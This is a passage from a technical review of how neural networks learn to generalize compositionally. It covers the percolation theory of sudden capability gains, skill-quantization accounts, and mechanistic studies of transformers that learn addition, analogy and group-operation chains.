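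These exponents stayed the same for models from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters. A larger model might still need fewer examples by some constant factor, but over this range the number it needs does not grow more slowly as the number of tokens increases.

Writing out the intermediate results did slow this growth. The exponent for three steps fell from 2.58 to 1.76, and tasks with two, three and five steps became almost equally demanding. An exponent below 2 probably holds only for the sizes tested, because each random table has about *n*² entries and the network can't infer entries it has never seen.

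Written steps helped less in a variant where the second token affects the answer twice, once through the intermediate result and once directly. Two pairs with the same intermediate result are interchangeable in this variant only if they also share their second token, so each training example supports fewer substitutions. With 50 tokens, networks mastered the ordinary two-step task from about 20,000 examples, but failed on the variant even with 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible combinations. Networks still did worse on the variant when they were trained with written steps or had 1.5 billion parameters. One network reached 96 percent accuracy after 36,000 passes over the data, but it had learned separate internal states for each value of the second token instead of one state for each intermediate result.

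### What scale can and cannot replace

The different results put the amount of variety needed at very different levels:

| Source | Possible combinations | Needed in training | Intermediate results shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schug and colleagues | Exponential in the number of modules | Linear in the number of modules | No |
| Abedsoltan and colleagues | *D*ᵀ tasks | About *D* ln(100*DT*) tasks | Yes |
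| Chang and colleagues, two steps | *n*³ inputs | About *n*² to *n*^2.5 inputs | No |

The gap is partly due to the rows counting different things. In the first two rows, a combination is a whole task with unlimited examples, while in the third it is a single input. The amount of shared structure also matters. Schug and colleagues give the student the teacher's own architecture, and Abedsoltan and colleagues show the model every step. Chang and colleagues do neither, so the network has to learn from the answers alone which pairs behave alike.

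In all the accounts, every part must appear in the training data, but they differ on how varied the combinations of parts must be. A pair of parts can be missing without much harm when the network is trained on the intermediate results. When it is trained only on the final answer, the data must include enough overlapping combinations to separate the contributions of the parts. The number needed depends on how much of the way parts combine is already built into the architecture.

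More examples of the same combinations can't meet these requirements. Wiedemer, Schug, Ahuja and their respective colleagues all assume unlimited data and still need conditions on which combinations occur. A larger network can make better use of data that determine the answer, as Redhardt and colleagues found, but it can't recover what the data don't determine. A built-in assumption can sometimes supply the missing information. Wiedemer and colleagues note that much less training data would be enough if all the component functions were known to be identical. A network that applied each function in the same way at every position could also fill an empty cell, but the parity results show that an ordinary transformer doesn't reliably do so.

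The theoretical conditions also treat support as either present or absent, although rare modules and weakly supported substitutions cause failures in practice. The graded measure of module coverage in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* fits the experimental results better, but calculating it requires a list of the functions in every training sequence. Nobody has such a list for real text and photographs, and Redhardt and colleagues leave open how to identify training data of these kinds that is varied enough for composition.

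## The percolation account of sudden gains in a formal language

The coverage conditions discussed so far apply to a finished training set, but a network that gets new examples at every step sees combinations gradually. Lubana and colleagues propose that such a network becomes able to work out the remaining combinations at a fairly sharp point, when those it has seen join into one large cluster. They tested this on a small transformer learning an invented language. Their theory explains well how one transition shifts as the language grows, but a simple count of the training sentences suggests that it places the transition far too early.

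### A definition that includes a cause

Lubana and colleagues call an ability emergent, as data, compute or model size grows, if it meets three conditions:

- Performance on a task that needs the ability improves discontinuously.
- Several tasks improve in this way at the same time.
- The model learns regularities in the process that generates the data, and the jump in the ability correlates directly with learning them.

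The idea comes from physics. When a liquid freezes, several of its properties change together because its particles settle into a crystal. Physicists track this change with an order parameter, a quantity that measures the underlying regularity. For a network learning a language, the share of its sentences that are grammatical could play this role, since every task that needs coherent sentences depends on grammar.

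This definition is narrower than Wei and colleagues' definition, which required only that performance improve unpredictably with model size. A late jump on a single task, such as the division table in the first grokking experiments, would not meet the narrower definition.

In a 2024 preprint, Lubana and colleagues required the improvement to be "nonlinear" and the learned structure to be instrumental to the ability. "Nonlinear" is too weak, because almost every learning curve bends somewhere. The published version changes this to "discontinuous", which is too strong because measurements taken at intervals can't show that a curve has a gap, and the percolation model predicts a bend, not a gap. The published third condition is also looser, because it requires only a correlation, which could have another cause.

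Neither version formally defines a regularity, so someone could name a shared regularity after the fact for almost any group of tasks that improved together. As a safeguard, Lubana and colleagues suggest building a test for the proposed regularity and using it to predict the jumps in a separate training run.

### A language with ten classes

The invented language has two layers of rules. The first is a probabilistic grammar, which builds a sentence by repeatedly replacing symbols at random. A sentence becomes a subject phrase and a verb phrase. The verb phrase then becomes a linking verb with a description ("is tall") or a verb with an object ("walked to the building"), each 40 percent of the time, or two verb phrases joined by a conjunction, 20 percent of the time. The result is a string of parts of speech with no words yet.

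The second layer, the type constraints, determines which words can appear together in a string. The language has 900 entities, which serve as subjects and objects, and 18,000 properties. It divides both equally among ten classes, and a property is valid only for entities of its own class. In English terms, a lawyer can be tall and walk, but a telephone can't. The words are arbitrary tokens such as "subj5" and "descriptor1496", so the network starts training with no information about them.

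Each class therefore has 90 entities and 1,800 properties, which make 162,000 valid pairs. The program links only 15 percent of these, chosen at random, and never uses the others in a training sentence. Each entity therefore appears with about 270 of the properties in its class. A network generalizes if it treats the unlinked pairs as valid too, although nothing in its training directly rewards it for doing so.

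The network is a transformer with two layers and two attention heads in each. It trained for up to 100,000 steps on batches of 128 newly generated sentences, so it almost never saw a sentence twice. It learned three tasks:

- In free generation, 80 percent of the training data, it writes a valid sentence from nothing.
- In unscrambling, 10 percent, it puts the shuffled words of a sentence back in order.
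- In conditional generation, also 10 percent, it writes a sentence containing given words.

### Three phases of training

| Approximate step | What the network learns | Effect on the other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Grammar | The share of correctly placed words in unscrambling starts to rise |
| 1,000 | Which subjects, verbs and objects go together | Unscrambling and conditional generation improve suddenly soon afterwards |
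| 10,000 | Which descriptive properties suit which entities | Both tasks begin a further, slower rise |

The middle transition is the most abrupt. Accuracy on combinations of subject, verb and object went from almost zero to perfect just as the network's grammar first reached its best level. The training loss on the individual tasks dropped at the same point, so the jump doesn't depend on an all-or-nothing score. The gain in unscrambling came mainly from sentences that need only grammar and suitable verbs.

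On descriptive properties, the network's accuracy stayed only a little above 10 percent until the last phase. Guessing would give 10 percent, because a random property belongs to the correct one of ten classes a tenth of the time. Accuracy then rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so each doubling of training added about the same number of percentage points, and progress per step slowed from the start of the rise. The "sudden" event in this phase is a change of slope on a logarithmic axis, much milder than the jump at 1,000 steps.

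Accuracy reached 30 to 35 percent, and Lubana and colleagues argue that a network relying on memorized pairs could not have done so well. Let *f* be the share of valid pairs that training can show (0.15), *B* the batch size, *t* the number of steps, |*C*| the number of classes, |*E*| and |*K*| the numbers of entities and properties, and *R* the number of times the network must see a pair to remember it. About a quarter of sentences describe an entity, so they estimate the highest accuracy for a memorizing network as

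0.1 + *f* × min(1, 0.25*Bt*|*C*| / (|*E*||*K*|*Rf*))

(The paper prints "max", but only "min" gives its result.) With *R* = 4 and 10,000 steps, the fraction inside the brackets is about 0.33 and the total is 15 percent. Even a network that had memorized every linked pair would reach only 25 percent.

This limit is correct when the experimenter picks the pairs at random, but in free generation the network picks them. A network that had memorized one suitable property for each entity, and always used it, would pass every check without generalizing. A more realistic memorizing network would have memorized a third of the linked pairs at 10,000 steps, as the formula assumes. If it used them as often as they occur in training and guessed the rest of the time, about 40 percent of its descriptions would be valid. An accuracy of 30 to 35 percent in freely written sentences therefore doesn't rule out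 memorization.

The preprint's appendix has better evidence, because it measured the probability the network assigned to sentences the researchers supplied. Sentences that could use any valid pair were only slightly less probable than sentences restricted to linked pairs. Once the network had learned the type constraints, sentences that combined words from the wrong classes became much less probable. This suggests it had learned something about whole classes. But these probabilities are for entire sentences, and much of a sentence doesn't depend on the description. The probability of the property alone, measured separately for linked and unlinked pairs, would be stronger evidence.

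### How a large cluster forms

To explain the last phase, Lubana and colleagues used percolation theory, which describes how clusters form when links appear at random. Its early uses included modeling how molecules enter a porous solid and how disease spreads through a community, according to the mathematics institute SLMath.

The entities of one class can be pictured as a column on the left, and the properties of that class as a column on the right. A line joins an entity to a property once the network has read a sentence that gives the entity that property. Early in training there are a few separate lines, but later some of them share an end. If the network has read that a lawyer is tall, that a student is tall and that a student is stoic, a path of three lines runs from "lawyer" through "tall" and "student" to "stoic". Lubana and colleagues suppose that the network can then infer that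 a lawyer may be stoic, even if it has never read this.

The point at which such paths suddenly become common follows from a short argument. Suppose each of the 162,000 pairs in a class has a link with probability *p*. Starting from one property, there are links to about 90*p* entities, and each of these has links to about 1,800*p* further properties. One round trip therefore turns one property into about 162,000*p*² new ones. If this number is below 1, the chain tends to die out and the cluster stays small. If it is above 1, the chain can keep growing until it covers a large part of the class. The percolation threshold is the value at which the number equals 1:

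*p*_c = 1/√(|*E*||*K*|)

For one class this is about 0.25 percent, or 402 links out of 162,000. At that point an average entity has four or five links, while four out of five properties have none. (Applied to the whole language of 900 entities and 18,000 properties, the formula gives 4,025 links, the same total as ten classes with 402 each.)

The standard equations for large random networks also give the share of pairs that lie in the large cluster:

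| Links in one class | Share of pairs with a direct link | Share of pairs in the large cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 201 | 0.12% | 0% |
| 402 | 0.25% | About 0% |
| 604 | 0.37% | 18% |
| 805 | 0.5% | 33% |
| 1,610 | 1% | 59% |

The cluster grows continuously from zero at the threshold, which physicists call a second-order transition. With only 90 entities in a class, the start would also be less sharp than these equations suggest.

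The paper's derivation also covers networks in which some nodes have many more possible links than others. A chain of links reaches these nodes more often, which lowers the threshold. This would matter for real text, where a few words are very common and most are rare.

The theory predicts that quadrupling the number of properties in a class will double the time to the transition. Increasing the properties from 1,800 to 7,200 quadruples the number of possible pairs but only doubles the threshold, from 402 links to 805. Because the network reads the same number of sentences at each step, it should take twice as many steps to reach the threshold.

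### Testing the square root

Lubana and colleagues trained networks on 16 languages with between 14,800 and 38,800 properties. As expected, the networks learned descriptive properties later when a language had more properties, but the extra properties did not affect how soon they learned grammar or the combinations of subjects, verbs and objects.

To measure the delay, the researchers divided the number of steps by a power of the number of properties, |*K*|^α, and looked for the value of α that made the transitions in the different learning curves line up. The theory predicts 0.5. The results from the preprint's appendix depend on the task and the measure:

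| Measure | Free generation | Unscrambling |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Average probability of a valid property | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Rank of a valid property among all properties | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Log-probability of a valid sentence | 0.5 | 2.0 |

In free generation, accuracy means the share of descriptions that are valid. The free-generation results fit the theory. They stayed at 0.5 when the researchers doubled the number of entities to 1,800 or used two classes instead of ten.

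The fit is less exact than the table suggests. The largest language had 2.6 times as many properties as the smallest, so an exponent of 0.5 would delay the transition by a factor of 1.6, and an exponent of 1 by a factor of 2.6. The researchers judged the alignment from plots. For some measures they also rescaled the vertical axis, because the theory concerns the size of the largest cluster, which they couldn't measure in a network. For the average probability in free generation, any exponent between 0.5 and 1 matched reasonably well when they rescaled both axes, but 0.5 aligned the transitions better when they rescaled only the horizontal axis.

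The exponent of 1.5 for unscrambling is clearly different, since it means a delay by a factor of 4.2 over the same range. Here the researchers could check the exponent by fitting two straight lines to each accuracy curve and taking the point where they meet, which gave a value of 1.4. With 1,800 entities, the exponent for accuracy rose to about 2. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for these values, though in the preprint they suspect an interaction with other mechanisms the network is learning. The main text of the published version no longer mentions the shift towards 2.

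Even in unscrambling, the rank of a valid property scaled with an exponent of 0.5. This rank measures only whether the network places properties of the right class near the top of its list. Knowledge of the classes may therefore spread in the same way in both tasks, while the network needs something else, which scales differently with the size of the language, to order a sentence correctly. The percolation theory would then apply only to learning the regularity itself. It would not predict when tasks that depend on the regularity improve, which a forecaster would most want to know.

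The formula also predicts that doubling the number of entities will delay the transition by a factor of 1.4, and that changing from ten classes to two will leave its timing unchanged, because the total number of links needed is the same. The researchers could check both predictions with networks they have already trained. The published results show the effect of varying the number of properties within each setting, but don't compare transition times between settings.

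### When the transition should happen

The batch size lets us calculate when the transition should happen. A batch of 128 sentences contains about 32 descriptions, or 3.2 for each class, so a class reaches the threshold of 402 links in about 126 steps. The network is then only beginning to write grammatical sentences, and the descriptive phase doesn't start until around 10,000 steps. Some of the loss curves in the appendix bend earlier, between 1,000 and 7,000 steps depending on the number of properties, but still much later than step 126. By step 10,000 the network has seen about 17,800 different pairs in each class, 44 times the threshold, and practically every entity and property has long been in the same cluster.

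A network might need many sentences to register a link. If this slowed the process by a constant factor, the square-root scaling would still hold, but the factor would have to be about 80, which the theory does not explain. More specific assumptions change the exponent as well as the time.

In their memorization estimate, Lubana and colleagues assume that the network needs to see a pair four times. If a link counts only after the pair has been seen four times, a class reaches 402 links at about 7,300 steps, which is much closer to the observed time. But each pair is rarer in a larger language, so it takes longer to appear four times. The transition would then scale with an exponent of about 0.85 instead of 0.5.

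The theory also assumes that the network can follow paths of any length, and according to the paper, the match with percolation is exact only under this assumption. Suppose instead that the network can infer a pair only from a path of three links, as in the example of the stoic lawyer. The average number of such paths between an entity and a property is about |*E*||*K*|*p*³, which reaches 1 when a class has about 3,000 links. This requires about 1,000 training steps, and the number of links needed grows as (|*E*||*K*|)^(2/3).

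| Assumption | Predicted transition | Exponent for the number of properties |
|---|---|---|
| One sighting per link, paths of any length | 126 steps | 0.5 |
| One sighting per link, paths of three links | About 1,000 steps | 0.67 |
| Four sightings per link, paths of any length | About 7,300 steps | 0.85 |

Both changes make the timing more realistic but move the exponent further from the one the researchers found. In its present form, the theory predicts how far the transition shifts as the language grows, but not when it occurs. Someone who had observed the transition in one language could still use the theory to forecast it in a larger one. An exponent of 0.67 would be hard to distinguish from 0.5 by eye, because it implies a delay by a factor of 1.9 instead of 1.6. The three rows would be easy to tell apart in languages with ten or a hundred times as many properties.

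### From a connected pair to an inferred pair

The theory needs a reason why a path between two words should lead a network to accept their combination. The paper expresses the idea with a table *D*, which has a 1 for every pair the network has seen and a 0 elsewhere. The products

*T*⁽ⁿ⁾ = (*DD*ᵀ)ⁿ*D*

then count paths, with each increase in *n* allowing two more links. For the words in the earlier example, with a telephone added that the network has seen described only as cordless:

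| | Tall | Stoic | Cordless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Student | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Telephone | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In *T*⁽¹⁾, the entry for "stoic lawyer" rises from 0 to 1 because one path of three links now joins the two words. The entry for "stoic telephone" stays at 0 no matter how large *n* gets.

This shows what a network could infer from the pairs it has seen, but the experiments don't show that the trained transformer does anything similar. It could plausibly do so by learning similar internal representations for words that occur in similar contexts. "Lawyer" and "student" would move closer together because both occur with "tall", and the network would then treat them alike with other properties. Percolation counts two words as connected even if only one path links them. For a network, however, a single shared property is weak evidence that two words should be treated alike,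 and similarity would probably fade along a chain of several words. Chang and colleagues found that networks substituted one pair of tokens for another much sooner when several shared contexts supported the substitution.

Connection alone would also be a poor rule for natural language. Lawyers and telephones can both be old, and this one link is enough to merge their clusters, so a network that followed every path would soon accept phrases like "stoic telephone". This can't happen in the invented language, because no property belongs to two classes. A learner of real text would do better to look for groups of words with many links inside the group and few links out of it, a problem statisticians call community detection. The preprint notes that the threshold for detecting such groups scales in the same way as the percolation threshold, but the published version omits this remark.

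If grouping words by overall similarity also becomes possible at a point that grows with the square root of |*E*||*K*|, then the exponent of 0.5 can't show that the network follows paths. Adding a few properties shared between classes would help separate the two explanations, because a network that follows paths would begin to confuse the classes, while one that groups words by similarity should keep most of them apart.

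### Accounts in which each skill has its own date

Other theories explain sudden gains without a threshold in how the data connect. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a network's knowledge comes in discrete chunks, or quanta, and that the network learns the most frequently used ones first. It learns each chunk abruptly, but the total loss falls smoothly because it averages over many chunks.

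In the model, this leads to a scaling law. Suppose the *n*th most common skill is useful in a share of the data proportional to 1/*n*^α, with α above 1. A network that has learned the *n* most common skills still makes errors on the rarer ones, so its remaining loss is proportional to 1/*n*^(α − 1). If the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, learning *n* skills takes a time proportional to *n*^α. With α = 2, for example, a network must learn twice as many skills to halve the remaining loss, which takes four times as much training.

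Michaud and colleagues confirmed the pattern on toy datasets. They also sorted a language model's behaviour into separate skills using its gradients, which show how each prediction would change its weights. They tentatively found that the frequencies of these skills roughly follow the power law that the theoretical model requires.

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024), worked out a version of this idea that one can solve with pencil and paper. Their task mixes many parity functions of the kind that Abedsoltan and colleagues used, some common and some rare. In their simplified network, the strength *r* of each skill is the product of two weights, so it grows slowly while both are small and then speeds up:

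d*r*/d*t* ∝ *f*_skill × *r*(1 − *r*)

Here *f*_skill is the skill's frequency in the data. The solution is an S-shaped curve, and a skill that is half as common takes twice as long to appear. Yang and colleagues found the same kind of curve for the weights in their two-layer model of concept learning. In both cases the sudden rise comes from the way the network learns, even if the data doesn't change at that point in training. The solvable model also gives formulas for how performance depends on training time, data, network size and compute.

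The accounts make different predictions for the invented language. If each pair of an entity and a property is a separate skill, doubling the number of properties halves the frequency of every pair, so the time to learn them should double, giving an exponent of 1. If "match words by class" is a single skill, it is useful in every descriptive sentence however many properties there are, so the exponent should be 0. Lubana and colleagues found an exponent of 0.5 in free generation, which matches neither prediction and favours percolation, as far as the measurements can be trusted. Neither percolation nor the account based on skills explains the exponent of 1.5 for unscrambling.

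As these two readings show, it is hard to tell in advance what counts as one skill under the quantization model. The model also defines "usefulness" only loosely. Gokhale (2023) tries to fill this gap in *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* by describing training as movement between the algorithms that a network could implement. However, the quantization model also covers skills that don't involve combining parts, where there are no links to count in a percolation analysis.

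The idea that a skill's frequency determines when it is learned also fits poorly with the order of events in the formal language. Accuracy on subjects, verbs and objects jumped just as grammar reached its best level, as if the network had to learn the grammar first. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) contrasts the quantization model with a "Domino model", in which the network learns skills one after another. In the Domino model, the loss falls equally fast with the number of parameters and the number of training steps, while the quantization model predicts a slower fall with steps than with parameters. According to the paper, the Domino prediction agrees better with published scaling laws, though the paper doesn't claim that the model is a full description. At α = 1, both models wrongly predict that adding parameters brings no power-law improvement.

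Power laws for the time of a transition also appear outside percolation. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) studied how transformers learn to concentrate their attention on a few tokens. Using a simplified theoretical model and small transformers trained on a form of linear regression, they found that the time this ability takes to emerge follows power laws that depend on the structure of the task. The evidence for percolation is therefore the specific exponent of 0.5, rather than the existence of a power law.

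A more direct comparison would keep the frequency of every word fixed and change only how the words connect. One language could link the entities and properties of a class at random, and another could divide the class into small groups with no links between groups. Accounts based on frequency predict nearly the same learning times for both, while percolation predicts that in the second language, pairs from different groups will never become inferable. The modular tasks of Redhardt and colleagues offer some support for percolation, because generalization fell when training never combined two groups of modules. That result does not show whether generalization begins suddenly.

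### Percolation in later work

Lubana and colleagues first presented the idea as a qualitative theory in a 2024 workshop paper, *The Concept Percolation Hypothesis*. The square-root prediction in the full paper made it possible to test the theory quantitatively. Since then, other accounts of learning have used percolation in a different sense.

Brill, in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), uses percolation to explain why loss falls as a power law. In his theory the clusters are a fixed feature of the data that the network has to learn, whereas in Lubana and colleagues' account the links accumulate during training. Exactly at the percolation threshold, cluster sizes follow a power law, with many small clusters and a few very large ones. If each cluster is a separate skill, this produces the uneven distribution of skills that Michaud and colleagues have to assume,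 and their quantization model becomes a special case of Brill's theory. But Brill's network learns the clusters gradually and in parallel, so his theory explains the smooth loss curve without requiring sudden gains in single abilities.

*Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* describes clusters that form in the network itself. It models training by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights using random batches of data, as a process that drives a network towards simpler subnetworks. Because of symmetries in the architecture, these subnetworks merge in blocks instead of one at a time, and each merger appears as a spike in the variance of an order parameter. The theory extends to Adam, the optimizer that trained the transformer of Lubana and colleagues, under a particular assumption about the noise in training. This kind of transition could occur even if the links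 between words in the data grew smoothly, so a sudden change during training is not enough to tell which of the two processes caused it.

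## What changes inside the network when composition appears

A network that starts to handle new combinations may have learned one component for each ability and a way to connect them, or it may have learned a separate solution for each kind of case in its training data. Both could produce the same answers, so researchers have to look inside the network to tell which it learned. Measuring its internal states provides only correlational evidence. To get causal evidence, researchers have to alter a component and check whether the behaviour changes.

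### One addition module for numbers and variables

In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a small transformer on sums whose terms can be numbers or variables. A sequence might contain c = 1, b = 17 and a = 42, followed by b + 19, which equals 36. Sums are modulo 59, so a + 19 would be 2. The 12 variables get new values in every sequence, so the network has to look them up in the sequence. It has two attention layers with one head each, and a single feed-forward layer after the second attention layer.

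The researchers held back about 30 percent of the 3,481 possible pairs of numbers, in every form. If training leaves out 1 + 3, it also leaves out c + 3 when c is 1, and 1 + c when c is 3. They also barred a few variables from one side of the sum. (The paper first says that b never came first in training, but later describes b as missing from second place.)

The trained network scored 99.4 percent on held-back pairs and 99.6 percent on variables in barred positions. The pairs test is easier than it looks if, as the description suggests, the program removed 1 + 3 without also removing 3 + 1, because about 70 percent of the held-back sums would have a mirror image in training. But a network that could only exploit mirror images would score about 70 percent, so the trained network must have generalized further.

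One of the paper's test sequences assigns a = 3, c = 58, d = 19, f = 6 and b = 47, then asks for b + f. The network produces its answer at the equals sign, in these steps:

| Layer | At the assigned numbers | At the equals sign |
|---|---|---|
| First attention layer | Each number picks up the name of its variable, so 47 carries "b" and 6 carries "f" | Picks up the names "b" and "f" from the sum |
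| Second attention layer | | Finds the numbers that carry these names and copies 47 and 6 |
| Feed-forward layer | | Computes 47 + 6 = 53 |

If the problem is written directly as 47 + 6, the second attention layer copies the two numbers from it, and the feed-forward layer does the same work as before. Ramesh and colleagues proposed a similar division of labour for function sequences, in which attention selects and the feed-forward layer computes.

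Several measurements support this account. Exoo and colleagues compared the vectors entering the feed-forward layer by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Sequences with the same underlying sum gave very similar vectors, whether the terms were variables or numbers. Linear probes could predict the network's output from the state after this layer but not from the state before it. The researchers also ran the addition circuit on pairs of numbers without the machinery that looks up variables. It gave the right answer for 99.94 percent of all pairs, missing only about two.

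The feed-forward layer adds by means of waves. In the unit that the paper shows, the input for the numbers *n* and *m* closely matches

cos(2π*kn*/59 + *α*) + cos(2π*km*/59 + *β*)

with *k* = 11. Such waves suit modular addition because they repeat every 59 steps, like positions on a clock face. Earlier work had found the same method in networks that only add.

This is good evidence that one module serves both kinds of question, but the network's design makes such sharing likely. With a single feed-forward layer, the network has nowhere else to build a second adder of this kind. It could have used different units of that layer for variables and for numbers, but the similarity of the vectors suggests it didn't. Most of the evidence is correlational, and the isolated circuit shows that these parts are sufficient for addition but doesn't show that the full network depends on them. A causal test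 would move the vector from one sequence into another and check whether the answer changes to match.

### Learning to add before learning to look up

In the main run, training went through three phases. During the first 5,000 steps, the network learned to add plain numbers, while the mechanism for looking up variables only began to form. Accuracy on sums with variables rose sharply between steps 5,300 and 5,400, as the equals sign began to attend to both terms of the sum and attention began to form between matching variable names in the second attention layer. Because the network could already add, better look-up directly improved its answers. This fits the multiplicative account, in which a combined ability appears only once its slowest component has been learned.

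The network still failed completely when b was the second term. It had an adder and a look-up method that worked for other variables, but attention from the equals sign to b was too weak in that position. This improved between steps 14,500 and 16,000. A second run showed the same order at different times, with k as the late variable.

The networks that Ramesh and colleagues trained on in-order sequences never made this kind of transfer, perhaps because each function appeared in only one position in the data. In this task, most variables appeared on both sides of the sum, which favours a look-up method that treats all names alike.

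The amount of training data mattered for both parts. After 30,000 steps, networks generalized to new pairs of plain numbers only if training had included at least about a quarter of all pairs. For sums of two variables, they needed roughly one training sequence with such a sum for every five with plain numbers.

Exoo and colleagues also offer a theory of how the look-up forms. It assumes that the adder and the first attention layer already work and that the second attention layer initially looks only at the numbers in the sum itself. They prove that one suitably sized training step on sums with one variable then adds the following term to the weights of the second attention layer:

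Σ_v *u_v*(*u_v* + *p*)ᵀ

Here *u_v* is the tag that marks variable *v*, and *p* is the vector for the position of the equals sign. At the equals sign, the term gives a score of 2 to the number with the right tag and 1 to any other assigned number. Attention weights grow exponentially with the score, so the right number gets about 2.7 times as much weight as each of the others. The right number scores higher because the adder's error falls when attention shifts towards the number that makes the sum correct, and across many sequences the shared tag identifies that number.

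The proof shows how an existing adder can guide the growth of a look-up circuit, but it assumes the order of learning. It also requires many more numbers and positions than variables. For the sizes in the experiment, the remaining error is of order 12/59 + 12/16, or about 0.95, before adding a term that depends on the scale of the outputs. This error is about as large as the signal, so the theorem describes a more idealized case than the network the researchers trained.

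### Analogy as one shift applied to many pairs

Composition reuses known relations in a chain. Analogy matches things that play the same role in different domains, as the sun in the solar system corresponds to the proton in an atom. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, built a task that tests both. It has two categories of invented entities with identical patterns of relations, and three kinds of fact:

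- An atomic fact links two entities in a category by a relation.
- A compositional fact starts from one entity and follows two relations to another.
- An analogical fact links an entity to its counterpart in the other category, using a special token, *f*.

The network trained on all three kinds of facts, except for a tenth each of the compositional and analogical facts, which were held out for testing. A one-layer transformer first fitted its training data, then generalized to the held-out compositional facts, and later to the analogical ones.

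The default settings make the compositional test easier than it sounds. Each category has ten entities and therefore 90 ordered pairs, and the program draws each pair's relation from 10,000 labels. Two pairs in the same category almost never share a label, so a network could work out the answer from the last relation and the starting entity's category, ignoring the first relation. This may be why composition followed training accuracy so closely, and why one layer was enough, whereas the two-fact circuits of Wang and colleagues used lower layers for the first fact and upper layers for the second.

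For analogy, the network appears to add the same vector *f* to every entity *s*, so that the entity's counterpart lies near *s* + *f*. This works only if the two categories are arranged alike in embedding space. Minegishi and colleagues measured this similarity with the Dirichlet energy, the sum of the squared distances ‖*hᵢ* − *hⱼ*‖² over all pairs of counterparts. If two counterparts move from 5 units apart to 1, their contribution falls from 25 to 1.

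The energy dropped substantially before performance on analogies improved. Attention from *f* to the starting entity also tended to rise beforehand. The direction from an entity to its counterpart came to match *f* as performance improved. This last measurement tests the proposed mechanism more directly than the energy does. If ten pairs all differed by the same long vector, they would be perfectly aligned for the shift, but their energy would be high. The researchers also point out that the energy changes if all the embeddings grow.

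Analogy was much more sensitive to the training conditions than composition:

| Condition | Analogy | Composition |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay of 0.01 or 0.1 instead of 0 | Appears sooner | Succeeds |
| Weight decay of 1 | Fails | Succeeds |
| Embedding width of 64 | Almost never appears | Improves steadily with width |
| Embedding width of 128 or 256 | More likely to appear | |
| Embedding width of 512 | Harder to learn again | |

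Deeper networks also did worse at analogy under the default settings, but tuning the learning rate restored high accuracy, so depth itself did not prevent analogy. The irregular effect of width may be partly due to chance. By the paper's definitions, the default task has ten analogical facts, so the tenth used for testing is one fact per run, and the researchers averaged only three runs.

With 100 relation labels instead of 10,000, analogy never appeared. With 1,000, the network learned analogy and later lost it, and the energy rose again during the loss. Alignment and analogy are therefore linked both when the ability is learned and when it is lost, but the evidence remains correlational. The experiments on weight decay and size change the training, which affects much else in the network besides the alignment. Minegishi and colleagues say their account of the mechanism still needs stronger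 causal tests, such as editing the embeddings directly.

### Shortcuts that fail on longer chains and new tasks

Networks do not always learn a reusable method. *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (Redman, Johnson and Robinson, 2026) compares two older language-model designs, BERT and ALBERT. BERT has separate weights in each layer, while ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, so it applies one operation repeatedly.

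Their task, LEGO (Learning Equality and Group Operations), uses the six rotations and reflections that leave a triangle looking the same. An input gives a chain of definitions in shuffled order, such as:

*a* = spin, *b* = *a* ∘ val, *c* = *b* ∘ reflect, *d* = *c* ∘ reflect

Here "val" changes nothing, and "reflect" swaps spin and mirror. The values are therefore spin, spin, mirror and spin. The researchers trained each network on three such two-state tasks in turn, which had the same structure but different symmetries. They trained on chains of four variables and tested on chains of up to six.

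On the first task, both designs learned the fourth variable perfectly. ALBERT also did well on the fifth and sixth, while BERT scored 50 percent on those, no better than guessing. ALBERT then learned the later tasks faster, which suggests it carried over a general method. BERT gained less from its earlier training, and one of its four runs failed to learn the later tasks at all.

The researchers examined smaller versions of ALBERT and BERT, with six layers and one attention head per layer. In ALBERT, each definition attended mainly to the one before it in the chain, as expected of a program that updates a value step by step. In BERT's later layers, attention from all the definitions converged on a single token in the first definition. The paper calls this a shortcut but does not identify the rule behind it. BERT may have counted reflections. In a two-state task, the final value depends only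 on the starting value and on whether the number of reflections is odd or even. A method tuned to count along four definitions could fail at the fifth.

The attention patterns are correlational evidence that ALBERT runs a loop, and the researchers say they have yet to show this causally. The comparison between ALBERT and BERT is better evidence that sharing weights helps, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' result on isolated facts. However, ALBERT also has fewer weights, which could itself favour simpler solutions. The researchers doubt this explanation because an earlier BERT with about as few weights did badly. But that BERT failed even on chains of the training length, so it could not show how a small BERT that had learned the task would generalize.

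Learning a general method did not keep the networks from forgetting old tasks. When networks of either design were trained on a new task, their accuracy on the old one fell to nearly zero. This is below the 50 percent expected from guessing between the old task's two values, so the networks had probably begun to answer with the new task's values. Mixing in 1 percent of the old training examples almost completely prevented the forgetting.

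Combining what the networks had learned in separate tasks was harder. In another experiment, the tasks shared one symmetry, and the test mixed all of them in one chain. On the fifth variable, the small ALBERT scored about 35 percent after learning the tasks separately, nearly 60 percent with old examples mixed in, and 85 percent when trained on mixed chains from the start. Gradually joining the tasks during training brought ALBERT, but not BERT, close to that last score. BERT seems to have kept its early shortcut even when it no longer suited the data.

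### When concepts combine cleanly in diffusion models

For images, the corresponding question is whether a model can carry out one part of a request without disturbing the others. In *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025) worked out conditions under which this is possible when a program combines the outputs of several models. They call a combination projective if it matches each source in the relevant respect. For example, an oil painting of a particular dog should match photographs of the dog in content and oil paintings in style.

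The program works with scores. A score is the direction in which to change each pixel to make an image more probable, and a diffusion model's noise estimate supplies it. If *s_b* is the score for a background and *sᵢ* the score for concept *i*, the combined score is

*s* = *s_b* + Σᵢ (*sᵢ* − *s_b*)

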